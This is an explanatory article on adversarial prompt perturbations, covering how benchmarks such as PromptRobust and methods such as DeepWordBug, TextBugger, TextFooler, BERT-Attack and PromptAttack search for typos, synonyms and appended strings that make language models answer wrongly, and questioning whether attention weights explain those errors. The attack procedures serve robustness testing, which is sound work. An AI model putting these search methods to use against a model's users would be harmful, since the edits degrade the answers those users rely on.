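# Simulated user errors in prompts, and whether attention explains why they mislead language models

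## What a prompt perturbation is, and what attention weights are

A prompt perturbation is a small change to the wording or spelling of an instruction to a language model that leaves the meaning intact for a human reader. Researchers introduce such changes and count how many more answers the model gets wrong. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for this kind of testing, gives a typical example. The clean instruction is "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer to the following problem related to", followed by a slot for the topic. The perturbed version changes only "instructor" to "iestructor" and "answer" to "answex".

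### Prompt and sample

In this example, the instruction is the prompt, and the mathematics problem after it is the sample, the item to which the instruction applies. Zhu and colleagues write the whole input as [P, x], where P is the prompt, x is the sample and the brackets mean that x directly follows P. If the tester adds a few solved examples, E, the input becomes [P, E, x]. Some requests, such as "Write a story about a fox", have a prompt but no sample.

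The model receives the prompt and the sample as one run of text, so the distinction between them matters mainly to the tester, who reuses the same prompt with many samples. PromptRobust's mathematics test puts each instruction in front of 160 problems of 20 types, so a typo in the instruction can spoil any of the 160 answers, while a typo in a problem can spoil only one. The benchmark applies seven kinds of perturbation to twelve prompts (three in each of four styles), which makes 84 perturbed prompts. With 160 problems each, that comes to 13,440 inputs per model on this dataset.

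Zhu and colleagues conclude that a perturbed prompt arguably does more harm than a perturbed sample. This is fair for a developer whose application runs one instruction on thousands of documents, but less so for a person who types one question into a chatbot, because a bad prompt then spoils only one answer.

### Tokens, and what a typo does to them

Language models process text as tokens rather than letter by letter. A program called a tokeniser first splits the text into these tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries, and the model looks up a learned list of numbers (a vector) for each. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer strings are split into several shorter pieces.

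A misspelling turns a common word into a rare string. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) asked models to name a word from its definition, for instance "cygnet" from "a young swan", and inserted stray characters into the definition. The tokeniser encodes "young" as one token but splits "youneg" into two, such as "you" and "neg". The model then gets the vector for a pronoun and the vector for a fragment that might begin "negative", rather than a slightly altered version of "young". It can recover the original word only from those two vectors and the surrounding words.

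This splitting is called fragmentation. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that tokenisers build words from smaller pieces using merges learned in advance, and one wrong letter can break a merge. Inserting "um" or "you know" also lengthens the input, but it adds familiar tokens and leaves the others unchanged.

A typo changes a word's letters and can also split the word into more tokens, but a word can be split this way without being misspelled. For example, "young" cut into "y" and "oung" is correctly spelled but occupies two unfamiliar tokens. Tsuji and colleagues built a second set of inputs with such splits, with the same number of tokens as the misspelled set, to separate the effect of a typo from the effect of an odd split.

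### How attention combines tokens

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector at every token position. Attention is the step that moves information between positions.

At each position the layer computes three new vectors by multiplying the current one by learned matrices. They go by the names query, key and value. To update one position, the layer takes that position's query and forms its dot product with the key of every position available to it: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. A large dot product means a good match. The layer divides each score by the square root of *d<sub>k</sub>*, the length of the key vectors, because dot products of long vectors tend to be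 large and large scores make training difficult. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares: it raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so that every share is positive and the shares add up to 1. These shares are the attention weights. Finally the layer adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

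$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The example below shows the update at "swan" for the three tokens "a", "young" and "swan". The numbers are invented, with *d<sub>k</sub>* = 4, and each value is simplified to a single number instead of a vector.

| Token | Query · key | Divided by √4 | *e* to that power | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
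|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 1 | 0.09 |
| young | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 6 | 1.47 |
| swan | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 2 | 1.33 |

The output at "swan" is 0.09 + 1.47 + 1.33 = 2.89. "Young" contributes more to it than "swan", even though its weight is little more than a third of that of "swan", because its value is larger. An attention weight is the share that one position gives another, not the other position's effect on the result.

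If a misspelling splits the middle word, "young", into the fragments "you" and "neg", the weights are spread over four tokens instead of three. Suppose "you" gets the scaled score that "young" had, 1, and "neg" gets the same score as "swan", 2. The weights become 0.054 for "a", 0.147 for "you", 0.399 for "neg" and 0.399 for "swan". The two fragments together hold 0.546, against 0.245 for the intact word, and the weight on "swan" has dropped from 0.665 to 0.399 although its score has not changed. Because the weights must add up to 1, any weight the fragments gain is lost by other tokens. This arithmetic shows that typos can divert attention, but measurements are needed to find out whether the fragments of real typos get high scores.

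When a transformer generates text, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. A mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. In an input [P, x], the prompt P comes before the sample x, so every position in the sample can attend to the fragments of a misspelled instruction.

All of this describes one attention head, and a transformer has many. In the translation model that Vaswani and colleagues built, each attention step has eight heads, each with its own matrices for queries, keys and values. Six layers process the source sentence, with one attention step each, and six generate the translation, with two each. That makes 144 separate sets of weights for one sentence pair, in a model that is small by present standards. Individual heads also appeared to learn different tasks, some of them related to the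 grammar of the sentence. A prompt therefore has no single attention map, and anyone who draws one has either chosen particular heads and layers or averaged over them.

After the first layer, the vector at "swan" already contains information from "young", so a weight on that position in the tenth layer is not a weight on the word "swan" alone. Each layer also has a feed-forward network, which transforms each position separately, and a direct connection that adds a step's input to its output. Information can pass through either of these without any change in the attention weights.

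### From perturbed samples to perturbed prompts

Fooling a model with tiny edits began with images. In the best-known case, an image classifier labeled a picture of a panda as a gibbon after researchers added a pattern too faint for people to see. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, applied the idea to text. Letters can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can, and the image method produced gibberish when applied directly to a sentence. They therefore used the classifier's gradients, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects the classifier's error, to find the phrases that mattered most, and edited only those. One edit replaced "film" with "flim", a misspelling from a published collection of real ones, and changed the classifier's label for the text from Film, with 99.6% confidence, to Company, with 99.0%.

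Computing gradients requires access to the model's internals. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018) considered attackers who lack that access and can only submit text and observe the output, as with Perspective, Google's service for detecting toxic messages. Its method, DeepWordBug, later produced "iestructor" and "answex".

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built the benchmark *Adversarial GLUE* (AdvGLUE) by applying 14 such methods to five standard language tasks, with edits such as changing "foolish" to "fo01ish". They discarded around 90% of the examples the methods generated, because the edit had changed the meaning or had misled human annotators too. The average score of ELECTRA (Large), a strong model at the time, fell from 93.16 on the ordinary tasks to 41.69 on the perturbed ones.

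AdvGLUE edits only samples. The models it targeted had been trained on each task and needed no instructions, so there was little else to edit. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, that large language models, by contrast, take every task as a prompt. The quality of the task description, the choice of examples and the length of the text therefore became possible sources of failure, alongside noise in the data. They class spelling mistakes as "general noise", together with bad grammar, ambiguity and mixed languages.

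PromptRobust made the move from samples to prompts in 2023, with 4,788 perturbed prompts across 13 datasets. (It first appeared as PromptBench, a name that Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *PromptBench*, kept for a larger software library that grew out of it.) It took over attack methods designed for samples and pointed them at the instruction. Formally, the attack looks for the edit δ that solves

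$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}} \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathcal{L}\big[f_{\theta}([P+\delta,\,x]),\,y\big]$$

Here *f*<sub>θ</sub> is the model, *y* is the correct answer to sample *x*, 𝓛 is the loss (a number that grows as the answer gets worse), 𝓓 is the dataset and 𝓒 is the set of edits that the rules allow, for instance those that keep the sentence close to the original. Older attacks on samples maximised the loss on one *x* at a time. This objective instead sums the loss over the dataset, to find a single edit to the instruction that raises the loss across all the samples.

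This is a searched perturbation, meaning an edit chosen because it makes the tested model do worse. Searching takes a lot of computation. Zhu and colleagues report that finding one adversarial prompt took about 100 passes through the dataset on average, which would be about 16,000 answers for the mathematics test.

Random perturbations use chance or a fixed rule to place the edit, regardless of the model's answers. In their 2026 experiments, Zhu and colleagues picked a set share of the words, from 5% to 30%, and in each one either replaced a random letter with one next to it on the keyboard or swapped two adjacent letters. They edited the questions themselves, which PromptRobust calls samples. Tsuji and colleagues mixed the two methods, using gradients to choose the most important words and then choosing the stray character and its position in the word at random.

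A score from random typos estimates how well a model handles ordinary carelessness, provided the typos resemble real ones. A score from a search for harmful edits is closer to the worst result that the rules permit. PromptRobust uses searched edits but presents them as stand-ins for users' mistakes. It applies the term "adversarial prompt" to both innocent slips and deliberate attacks, which it acknowledges is a slight abuse of terminology. So one question is whether such tests measure the effect of everyday errors or the existence of rare bad wordings that a long search can find.

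PromptRobust claimed that perturbed words cause wrong answers by drawing the model's attention away from the text that matters. Zhu and colleagues named a version of this claim "attention diversion" in 2026. High attention weights on a typo are not enough to test it. The weights might shift because the model is going wrong for some other reason, or because it is using the typo's fragments to work out the intended word. In neither case would the shift explain the error.

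## How misspellings and word substitutions are generated

### Random typos

The simplest way to simulate typing errors is to place them at random, as Zhu and colleagues did in their 2026 experiments on reasoning questions. They replaced letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard, which they call keyboard noise, turning "explains" into "expkains". They also swapped adjacent letters, turning "melted" into "meltde".

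The study's main results use a typo rate of 10% of the words, so a 50-word question gets five typos. Because the typos are placed at random, Zhu and colleagues ran each test with three random seeds (the starting numbers that fix a program's random choices). The standard deviation of the accuracy was usually below one percentage point, partly because accuracy was averaged over 1,000 questions per task. The effect on any one question may still depend heavily on whether a typo falls on "the" or on a word essential to the problem.

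Rules like these need no access to the model, so a tester can give every model the same misspelled questions. They don't always produce a misspelling, though. Swapping the two l's in "following" changes nothing, and swapping the middle letters of "from" gives "form". Typos are more likely to form real words than *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, the paper behind DeepWordBug, suggests. It argues that this is very unlikely because there are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings and a dictionary often holds no more than 50,000 words. But a typo is one slip away from a real word, and strings that close to a word are more likely to be words themselves than strings drawn from all 8 billion, especially if they are short.

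### How a search finds a harmful edit

PromptRobust generates its misspellings and synonyms by searching for the permitted edit that maximizes the model's total loss over the dataset. A large total loss doesn't require every answer to be wrong, although Zhu and colleagues describe the aim as incorrect responses to all the samples. An edit that makes half the answers much worse and leaves the rest unchanged can raise the total more than one that makes every answer slightly worse.

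Testing every possible edit is out of the question. The mathematics prompt quoted earlier has 13 words. If each had 50 possible replacements, there would be 51<sup>13</sup> versions of the prompt, or about 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup>. The search methods are therefore greedy, which means that they deal with one word at a time, keep the best result so far and never go back to reconsider. In outline, the procedure is this:

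1. Score each word by removing it and measuring how much worse the model does.
2. Rank the words by score.
3. Take the highest-ranked word, generate candidate edits for it, and throw out any that break the constraints.
4. Query the model with each remaining candidate.
5. Keep the most harmful candidate if it does more damage than the current version. Otherwise leave the word alone.
6. Stop if the attack has succeeded or no words remain. If not, go on to the next word.

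The four methods that PromptRobust borrowed for this purpose were all designed to attack single samples, where the usual word score is

$$I(w_i)=F_Y(X)-F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$$

*X* is the sentence, *X*<sub>∖*w<sub>i</sub>*</sub> is the same sentence without the word *w<sub>i</sub>*, and *F<sub>Y</sub>* is the model's confidence in the correct label *Y*. A word whose removal costs the model a lot of confidence gets a high score. For a prompt, the natural equivalent is the drop in performance over the whole dataset when the word is missing. (Zhu and colleagues also use deletion scores for a different purpose, to explain the model's errors.)

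Suppose a model given the prompt "Classify this review by sentiment" correctly labels 90 reviews in a dataset of 100 film reviews. The figures in this example are invented. The tester deletes each word from the prompt in turn and runs the shortened prompt on all 100 reviews.

| Word deleted | Reviews still correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 78 | 12 |
| this | 89 | 1 |
| review | 84 | 6 |
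| by | 90 | 0 |
| sentiment | 60 | 30 |

The tester starts with "sentiment" and tries three misspellings. The model classifies 82 reviews correctly with "sentimant", 76 with "sentimet" and 71 with "setniment". The tester keeps "setniment" and, with that typo still in place, tries misspellings of "Classify". "Clasify" gives 72 correct answers, "Classofy" 69 and "Clsasify" 66, so the tester keeps "Clsasify". Three misspellings of "review" then give 66, 67 and 68. None lowers the score below 66, so the tester leaves "review" spelled correctly. If the tester skips "this" and "by" as grammatical filler, the search ends here with "Clsasify this review by setniment" and 66 correct answers.

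The search took 15 passes through the dataset: one for the clean prompt, five for the deletions and nine for the misspellings. It isn't guaranteed to find the most harmful pair of typos. "Sentimet" and some misspelling of "Classify" might have done more damage together than the pair it found, but the search had already dropped "sentimet". PromptRobust's misspelling attacks also forbid a second edit to the same word, so they can't change "setniment" again to make it more harmful.

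Deleting a word also gives only a rough estimate of the effect of misspelling it. In the example, the model gets 30 fewer answers right when "sentiment" is removed but only 19 fewer when it is misspelled, since the model can still partly recognize the word.

An attack on a single sample can stop when the model's label changes. A prompt used for 100 reviews has no single label to change, so the tester needs another stopping rule, such as running out of words or reaching a target accuracy. PromptRobust adapted most of its attacks from TextAttack, an open-source attack library, and refers readers to its code for the detailed settings.

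### DeepWordBug and TextBugger

DeepWordBug is the simplest of the four and skips part of the procedure. It ranks the words and misspells them in order, starting with the highest-ranked, without checking whether each misspelling harms the model's performance.

Its designers proposed four ways to score a word. The Replace-1 score compares the model's output on the full text with its output after a marker for "unknown word" has taken the word's place. The temporal head score looks only at the text up to that point, and the temporal tail score only at the text from that point on:

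$$\text{THS}(x_i)=F(x_1,\dots,x_i)-F(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

$$\text{TTS}(x_i)=F(x_i,\dots,x_n)-F(x_{i+1},\dots,x_n)$$

For "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", the head score compares "This is definitely my favorite" with "This is definitely my", and the tail score compares "favorite restaurant" with "restaurant". The combined score is the head score plus λ times the tail score.

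A way of ranking words that works well against one network design can be useless against another. Head and tail scores suit recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word after another. Ranking by tail score cut a recurrent network's accuracy by 68% of its original value, averaged over eight datasets, compared with 44% for head score and 7% for picking words at random. Against a convolutional network that read text as characters, the head score did no better than random choice (11% for both), and Replace-1 worked best, at 49%.

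After ranking the words, DeepWordBug edits them in order until it reaches its limit on edits. In each word, it swaps two adjacent letters, replaces a letter with a random one, deletes a letter or inserts one, so "Team" becomes "Taem", "Texm", "Tem" or "Tezam". Its misspellings in PromptRobust's mathematics prompt, "Iestructor" and "answex", each replace a letter with one that isn't next to it on the keyboard.

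Skipping the check made sense for the word-based models of 2018, which gave every word outside their fixed dictionary the same "unknown" vector. "Taem" and "Texm" were therefore identical to the model, and the experiments showed that the choice of edit mattered little. A current language model's tokeniser splits the two strings into different fragments, so one misspelling can be much worse than another, and trying several is more useful in a search.

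Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, added that trial. Their method makes five versions of each important word and keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most. These are the five edits, with their results for "foolish":

| Edit | Result | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a space | f oolish | Only in words under six letters |
| Delete a letter | folish | Never the first or last letter |
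| Swap two adjacent letters | fooilsh | Only in words over four letters, and never the first or last letter |
| Substitute a character | fo0lish | A lookalike, such as "0" for "o", or a neighbouring key |
| Substitute the word | silly | One of the five nearest words in a space of word vectors |

The rule for spaces exists because a space might split a long word into two real ones. The paper's own example, "foolish", breaks this rule because it has seven letters.

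The fifth edit makes TextBugger a hybrid of character-level and word-level attacks, although PromptRobust counts it as character-level. In the mathematics prompt, TextBugger produced the typo "instructorr" and the correctly spelled plural "answers" where the singular was needed. PromptRobust also lists repeating a letter, as in "instructorr", among its character-level edits, but this isn't one of TextBugger's original five.

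For long texts, TextBugger first selects which sentences to attack. It runs the classifier on each sentence separately, drops those whose label differs from that of the whole document, and ranks the rest by the classifier's confidence. Within a sentence, it uses the deletion score. After each edit, it checks that the altered text is still similar enough to the original, and abandons the attack on that text if it isn't.

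Li and colleagues report that, on film reviews sent to Amazon's sentiment service, TextBugger edited 1.2% of the words and changed the label of every review the service had classified correctly. DeepWordBug edited 10% of the words and succeeded 68.1% of the time. They attribute such differences partly to DeepWordBug picking its edit at random instead of trying the possible edits first.

### TextFooler and BERT-Attack

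Misspellings are easy to see, and a spellchecker can catch many of them. TextFooler, the method introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), instead replaces whole words with synonyms so that the altered sentences look natural and grammatical. In one negative film review, it changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the classifier's label switched from negative to positive.

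TextFooler ranks words by the deletion score, with an addition for words whose removal is enough to change the label. If deleting *w<sub>i</sub>* moves the model from the correct label *Y* to a wrong label *Ȳ*, the score also includes the confidence that the wrong label gained:

$$I(w_i)=\big[F_Y(X)-F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})\big]+\big[F_{\bar Y}(X_{\setminus w_i})-F_{\bar Y}(X)\big]$$

For example, if confidence in *Y* falls from 0.8 to 0.3 and confidence in *Ȳ* rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The method then removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to make the text ungrammatical.

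TextFooler finds synonyms using word embeddings, which are lists of numbers, or vectors, that place words with similar uses close together. Ordinary embeddings are a poor source of synonyms because opposites occur in similar sentences, so "worst" and "better" are close neighbours in one widely used set. TextFooler uses a set that other researchers had adjusted for finding synonyms. For each word, it takes up to 50 of the nearest neighbours with a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

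These candidates go through two filters. The first keeps only words with the same part of speech, so that a noun replaces a noun. The second puts each candidate into the sentence and checks, again by comparing vectors, that the sentence's meaning stays close enough to the original. TextFooler then queries the model with the remaining candidates. If any change the label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original and stops. If none do, it keeps the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

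The second filter removes some bad suggestions. In "their computer animated faces are very expressive", TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective", and without the filter it would have used "diction". But Jin and colleagues list three kinds of remaining error. The substitute can fit the wrong sense of a word, as when "One man shows the ransom money" became "One man testify the ransom money". It can break the grammar, as when "biking" became "motorcycle". It can also shift the meaning enough to change the correct answer. If the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, "a kid is running" follows from "a kid with red hat is running", but no longer does once "kid" is replaced with "girl".

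A synonym list gives the same replacements for a word whatever sentence it appears in. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead takes its replacements from BERT, a language model trained to predict missing words from the text on both sides. Most of the classifiers it attacks are also versions of BERT, trained further for a particular task.

BERT-Attack scores a word by replacing it with a blank marker and measuring how far the classifier's output for the correct label falls. It attacks only a set percentage of the highest-scoring words. To find replacements, it gives BERT the complete sentence, with the original words visible, and takes the *K* most probable words at each position. This tends to produce words closer in meaning to the original than filling in a blank would, since a blank in place of "cat" in "I like the cat" could just as well be "dog". A single run of BERT supplies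 candidates for the whole sentence.

Rare words need an extra step, because BERT represents them as several fragments. Ten suggestions for each of three fragments give 1,000 combinations. BERT-Attack joins each combination into a word, uses BERT to rate how probable it is, and keeps the *K* most probable.

A replacement word can fit the context and still change the meaning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that BERT's candidates can be antonyms of the original word or unrelated to it. The method uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, but only when the task is to classify sentiment. One of the published examples changes "highly recommend" to "inordinately recommend", and another changes "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies".

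### Choosing the word and choosing the replacement

A search first picks a word to attack, then picks a harmful edit to it. Experiments that switch off parts of the method give an idea of how much each choice contributes.

Jin and colleagues replaced the word ranking with random selection, while keeping the share of edited words and the synonym procedure the same. A BERT classifier that scored 86.0% on short film reviews fell to 11.5% under the full attack but only to 68.3% with random selection. On news articles, its score fell from 94.2% to 12.5% under the full attack and to 80.8% with random selection. This suggests that most of the damage depends on using the ranking to choose which words to replace.

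BERT-Attack's results suggest that the order in which words are attacked matters less. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a classifier's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 7.9% when the attack started with the most important words, to 20.2% when it took words in random order, and to 27.2% when it started with the least important. The results probably differ largely because TextFooler's random version was limited to the same share of words, while BERT-Attack could edit more (15.0% of the words when it started with the least important, against 8.8% when it started with the most important). Given enough attempts, an attack can cause most of the drop in accuracy by trying many replacements and keeping the most harmful, almost regardless of which words it starts with.

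Changing words at random, without such selection, had little effect on these classifiers. In the TextBugger experiments, altering a random 10% of the words succeeded in at most 2.7% of cases, compared with 80% to 95% for the full method. A test that picks words by chance but tries several edits and keeps the most harmful is therefore still a search.

### What the constraints permit and miss

Without constraints, a search could replace the prompt with gibberish. PromptRobust limits each method with one or two numerical thresholds.

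| Method | Source of edits | Limit in PromptRobust |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Four random letter edits | Edit distance of at most 30 |
| TextBugger | Letter edits and nearby words | Sentence similarity of at least 0.8 |
| TextFooler | Synonyms from word embeddings | Word similarity of at least 0.6 and sentence similarity of at least 0.84 |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's predictions | Sentence similarity of at least 0.8 |

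Edit distance is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Most of DeepWordBug's edits add 1 to it, and a swap of two letters adds 2. The limit of 30 comes from the original experiments, where the texts averaged between 41 and 190 words. It hardly restricts the edits to a prompt. The mathematics prompt has 13 words, and no word may change twice, so even a swap in every word would reach only 26. A longer prompt from the benchmark, a 22-word instruction to judge grammar, ended up with five single-letter substitutions, such as "Lool" for "tool" and "deciRe" for "decide". Its edit distance is only 5, so something other than the limit stopped the search.

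Edit distance also doesn't measure changes in meaning. Changing "not" to "now" is an edit distance of only 1 but can reverse an instruction, while the harmless change from "instructor" to "teacher" is a distance several times larger. Edit distance also doesn't show when a text has too many typos for a reader to recover its meaning. Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, raise this objection to DeepWordBug, warning that excessive misspellings may change the meaning irreversibly.

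Sentence similarity is meant to measure meaning directly. A separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns the clean and the edited prompt into vectors **p** and **q**, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$S(\mathbf{p},\mathbf{q})=\frac{\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{q}}{\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert}$$

The thresholds of 0.8 and 0.84 look strict compared with what the original methods achieved. When TextFooler targeted BERT, its edited film reviews, about 20 words long, had an average similarity of 0.65. However, Jin and colleagues say the encoder is less sensitive to changes of meaning in texts under about 20 tokens, and many prompts are about that short. When they removed the sentence filter, the average similarity of the film reviews dropped from 0.65 to 0.58, but for sentences of about eight words it only dropped from 0.45 to 0.44.

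TextFooler turned the mathematics prompt into "As a mathematics prof, calculate the address to the following problem". "Address" and "answer" are close in meaning as verbs, since one can address or answer a complaint, and both can be nouns, so neither the word vectors nor the part-of-speech filter would reject the substitution. PromptRobust also set the threshold for word similarity at 0.6, below the 0.7 used in the original experiments, which allows substitutes that are less similar. Zhu and colleagues say they tuned these settings to get more appropriate synonyms, and the high sentence-similarity threshold may partly offset the lower word threshold.

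BERT-Attack changed "calculate the answer" to "calculate the sum", which is fluent but is a different instruction. If the problem requires a product and the model adds the numbers, it has followed the prompt, but the benchmark counts this as a robustness failure. Typos rarely cause this problem because a reader can usually recover the intended word, whereas a correctly spelled wrong word gives no sign that another was meant.

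For misspelled prompts, the sentence filter's score depends partly on how well its encoder, also a language model, handles typos. The filter can therefore reject a misspelling that anyone could read easily, or accept one that a person would find confusing. Because the score threshold is only a proxy for human judgement, people have to check separately whether the edited prompts still mean the same thing.

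### The cost of searching

Researchers measure the efficiency of attacks on single samples in queries, the number of times an attack runs the target model. On film reviews of about 215 words, TextFooler needed an average of 1,134 queries per review and BERT-Attack needed 454. An earlier method, which evolved a population of altered sentences over many generations, needed 6,493. Jin and colleagues found that the number of queries TextFooler needs grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, at roughly two to eight per word, with more per word for short texts.

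When an attack targets a prompt, each query requires running the model on the dataset once. At eight queries per word, a 13-word prompt would need 104 passes through the dataset, which fits PromptRobust's average of about 100. For one of the benchmark's four largest datasets, which have 1,000 samples each, the model must produce about 100,000 answers per adversarial prompt. Creating a random typo requires no answers from the model, and testing it takes one pass.

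Because of this expense, Zhu and colleagues tested on selections from the datasets, which they cut further to 200 samples for ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the standard language tasks. Running the search against GPT-4 would have cost too much, so they gave it the prompts that had misled ChatGPT. Because the edits in those prompts were chosen for their effect on ChatGPT, GPT-4's results are not directly comparable with those of models the search was run against.

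Another drawback of a small dataset is that PromptRobust's formulas use the same data to find the harmful prompt and to measure the harm. Even a harmless edit may change a few answers by chance, and a search that picks the worst of many results will favour edits that happened to lower performance on those samples. Some of the measured drop could therefore disappear on new samples. Searching on one half of the data and reporting the result on the other would fix this.

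## How sentences are added, padded or rephrased

### Appended tautologies and random strings

A tester can also leave a prompt's wording intact and add text that should not matter. PromptRobust does this with two methods, StressTest and CheckList, which it took from earlier work with a different purpose.

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) introduced StressTest in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. They studied models that compare two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). A sample of the best model's mistakes suggested that it used shortcuts. It tended to answer "neutral" when the sentences shared very few words, and "contradiction" when there was a strong negation such as "not". The researchers then designed additions that would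 trigger these shortcuts without changing the right answer.

The additions are tautologies, statements that are true in every situation. Joining one to a sentence with "and" doesn't change whether the sentence is true (*p* ∧ True = *p*). If "The country's history has been turbulent" follows from a premise, then so does "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true". The table shows how the model whose mistakes were studied earlier scored with each addition. Random guessing would score 33%.

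| Test | Addition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | None | 74.2% |
| Word overlap | "and true is true" after the hypothesis | 47.2% |
| Negation | "and false is not true" after the hypothesis | 39.5% |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" five times after the premise | 48.2% |

People did much better, matching the correct label 91% of the time on the word-overlap test and 85% on the length test, which is close to the agreement on ordinary sentence pairs.

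PromptRobust appends the same three phrases to the end of an instruction, where the logical argument no longer holds because an instruction has no truth value for a tautology to preserve. In the mathematics prompt, the added phrase comes just before the slot for the topic and produces "the following problem related to and false is not true", followed by a topic such as "probability". Another of the benchmark's tasks is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. If the model reads the added words as the start of that sentence, it has good reason to answer "unacceptable", and the benchmark may count this as an error.

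CheckList (2020) includes invariance tests, which make a change that shouldn't affect the answer and check that the answer stays the same, according to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026). *An LLM Can Fool Itself* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes the relevant changes as random web addresses and meaningless account names, like those around many social media posts. PromptRobust instead generates 50 random strings of ten letters and digits and adds one to the end of the prompt. The mathematics prompt then asks for the answer to a problem "related to KjPJJ2a7RB". The string appears where the topic belongs, so a reader could take it for a name or a code rather than noise.

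### Fillers

Fillers are a more natural kind of padding. Someone who dictates a question may say "um", "you know" or "I mean", and the transcription software may leave these in. A tester can simulate this by inserting fillers into randomly chosen gaps between words. "A train travels 60 miles in two hours" might become "A train, um, travels 60 miles in, you know, two hours".

The choice of filler matters because some fillers, unlike "um", have other meanings. "Like" before a number can mean "about", so "travels like 60 miles" is arguably a different problem. Adding fillers also doesn't simulate other features of dictated text, such as misheard words, missing punctuation and sentences that the speaker abandons and restarts.

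### Paraphrase by translation

PromptRobust's remaining method rewords the whole instruction. GPT-4 writes ten versions of an English prompt in each of six languages: Chinese, French, Arabic, Spanish, Japanese and Korean. Google's translation service then turns them into English, which gives 60 rewordings per dataset. Zhu and colleagues call this a semantic-level attack, meant to imitate how people from different countries express themselves.

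GPT-4 and the translation service write the paraphrases without using the tested model's responses, so this step is not a search. But the benchmark counts only one perturbed prompt for each clean prompt and method, so the 60 rewordings, like the 50 random strings, have to be narrowed down somehow. Keeping the most harmful one would fit the benchmark's purpose, and would amount to a small search.

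Translation can also change how much information an instruction contains. The mathematics prompt came back as "Compute the result of {}.", where the braces mark the slot. The text before the slot shrank from 13 words to four, losing the mathematics instructor and the phrase "the following problem", which indicated that a problem would come after the instruction. In the original, the slot followed "related to" and held a topic. If the tester still fills it with a topic, the new prompt reads, for example, "Compute the result of probability." A model that does worse with this prompt may be sensitive to wording, or it may be missing information. To separate the two, a tester could write a short English prompt with the same details missing and compare the scores.

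The choice of clean prompts can also exaggerate the harm done by rephrasing. Zhu and colleagues wrote ten prompts of each type and kept the three that performed best. Suppose the ten prompts score 70% on average and the best three score 78% (invented figures). A new wording as good as the average of the ten would score about 70%, and the benchmark would record a loss of about a tenth, even though nothing is wrong with the new wording. This affects misspelled prompts less, because they keep most of the chosen prompt's wording, while a paraphrase may keep almost none. The differences between clean prompts can be large. ChatGPT's accuracy on the mathematics problems averaged 13.14%, with a standard deviation of 8.48 percentage points.

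### Asking the model to write its own perturbations

A language model can also do the perturbing. In PromptAttack, the method that Xu and colleagues introduced, the tested model receives a request to rewrite a sample so that it will itself misclassify the result. PromptAttack edits samples and leaves the instruction alone. Its request has three parts:

1. The original sample and its correct label, for instance a film review and the label "negative".
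2. The objective, which is a new sentence that keeps the meaning but that a classifier should label "positive".
3. One of nine instructions for making the change.

In the paper's first version, Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023) measured each instruction's success rate on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. This is the share of samples that the model classified correctly before the edit and incorrectly after it, averaged over six test sets. In some runs, the request also included five examples of the edit.

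| Level | Instruction | Success without examples | Success with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Put typos in up to two words | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Character | Change up to two letters | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| Character | Add up to two characters at the end | 8.9% | 10.4% |
| Word | Replace up to two words with synonyms | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Word | Delete up to two unimportant words | 5.3% | 8.4% |
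| Word | Add up to two neutral words | 9.7% | 13.4% |
| Sentence | Add a meaningless account name | 13.7% | 15.2% |
| Sentence | Paraphrase | 9.6% | 15.0% |
| Sentence | Change the sentence structure | 11.8% | 17.0% |

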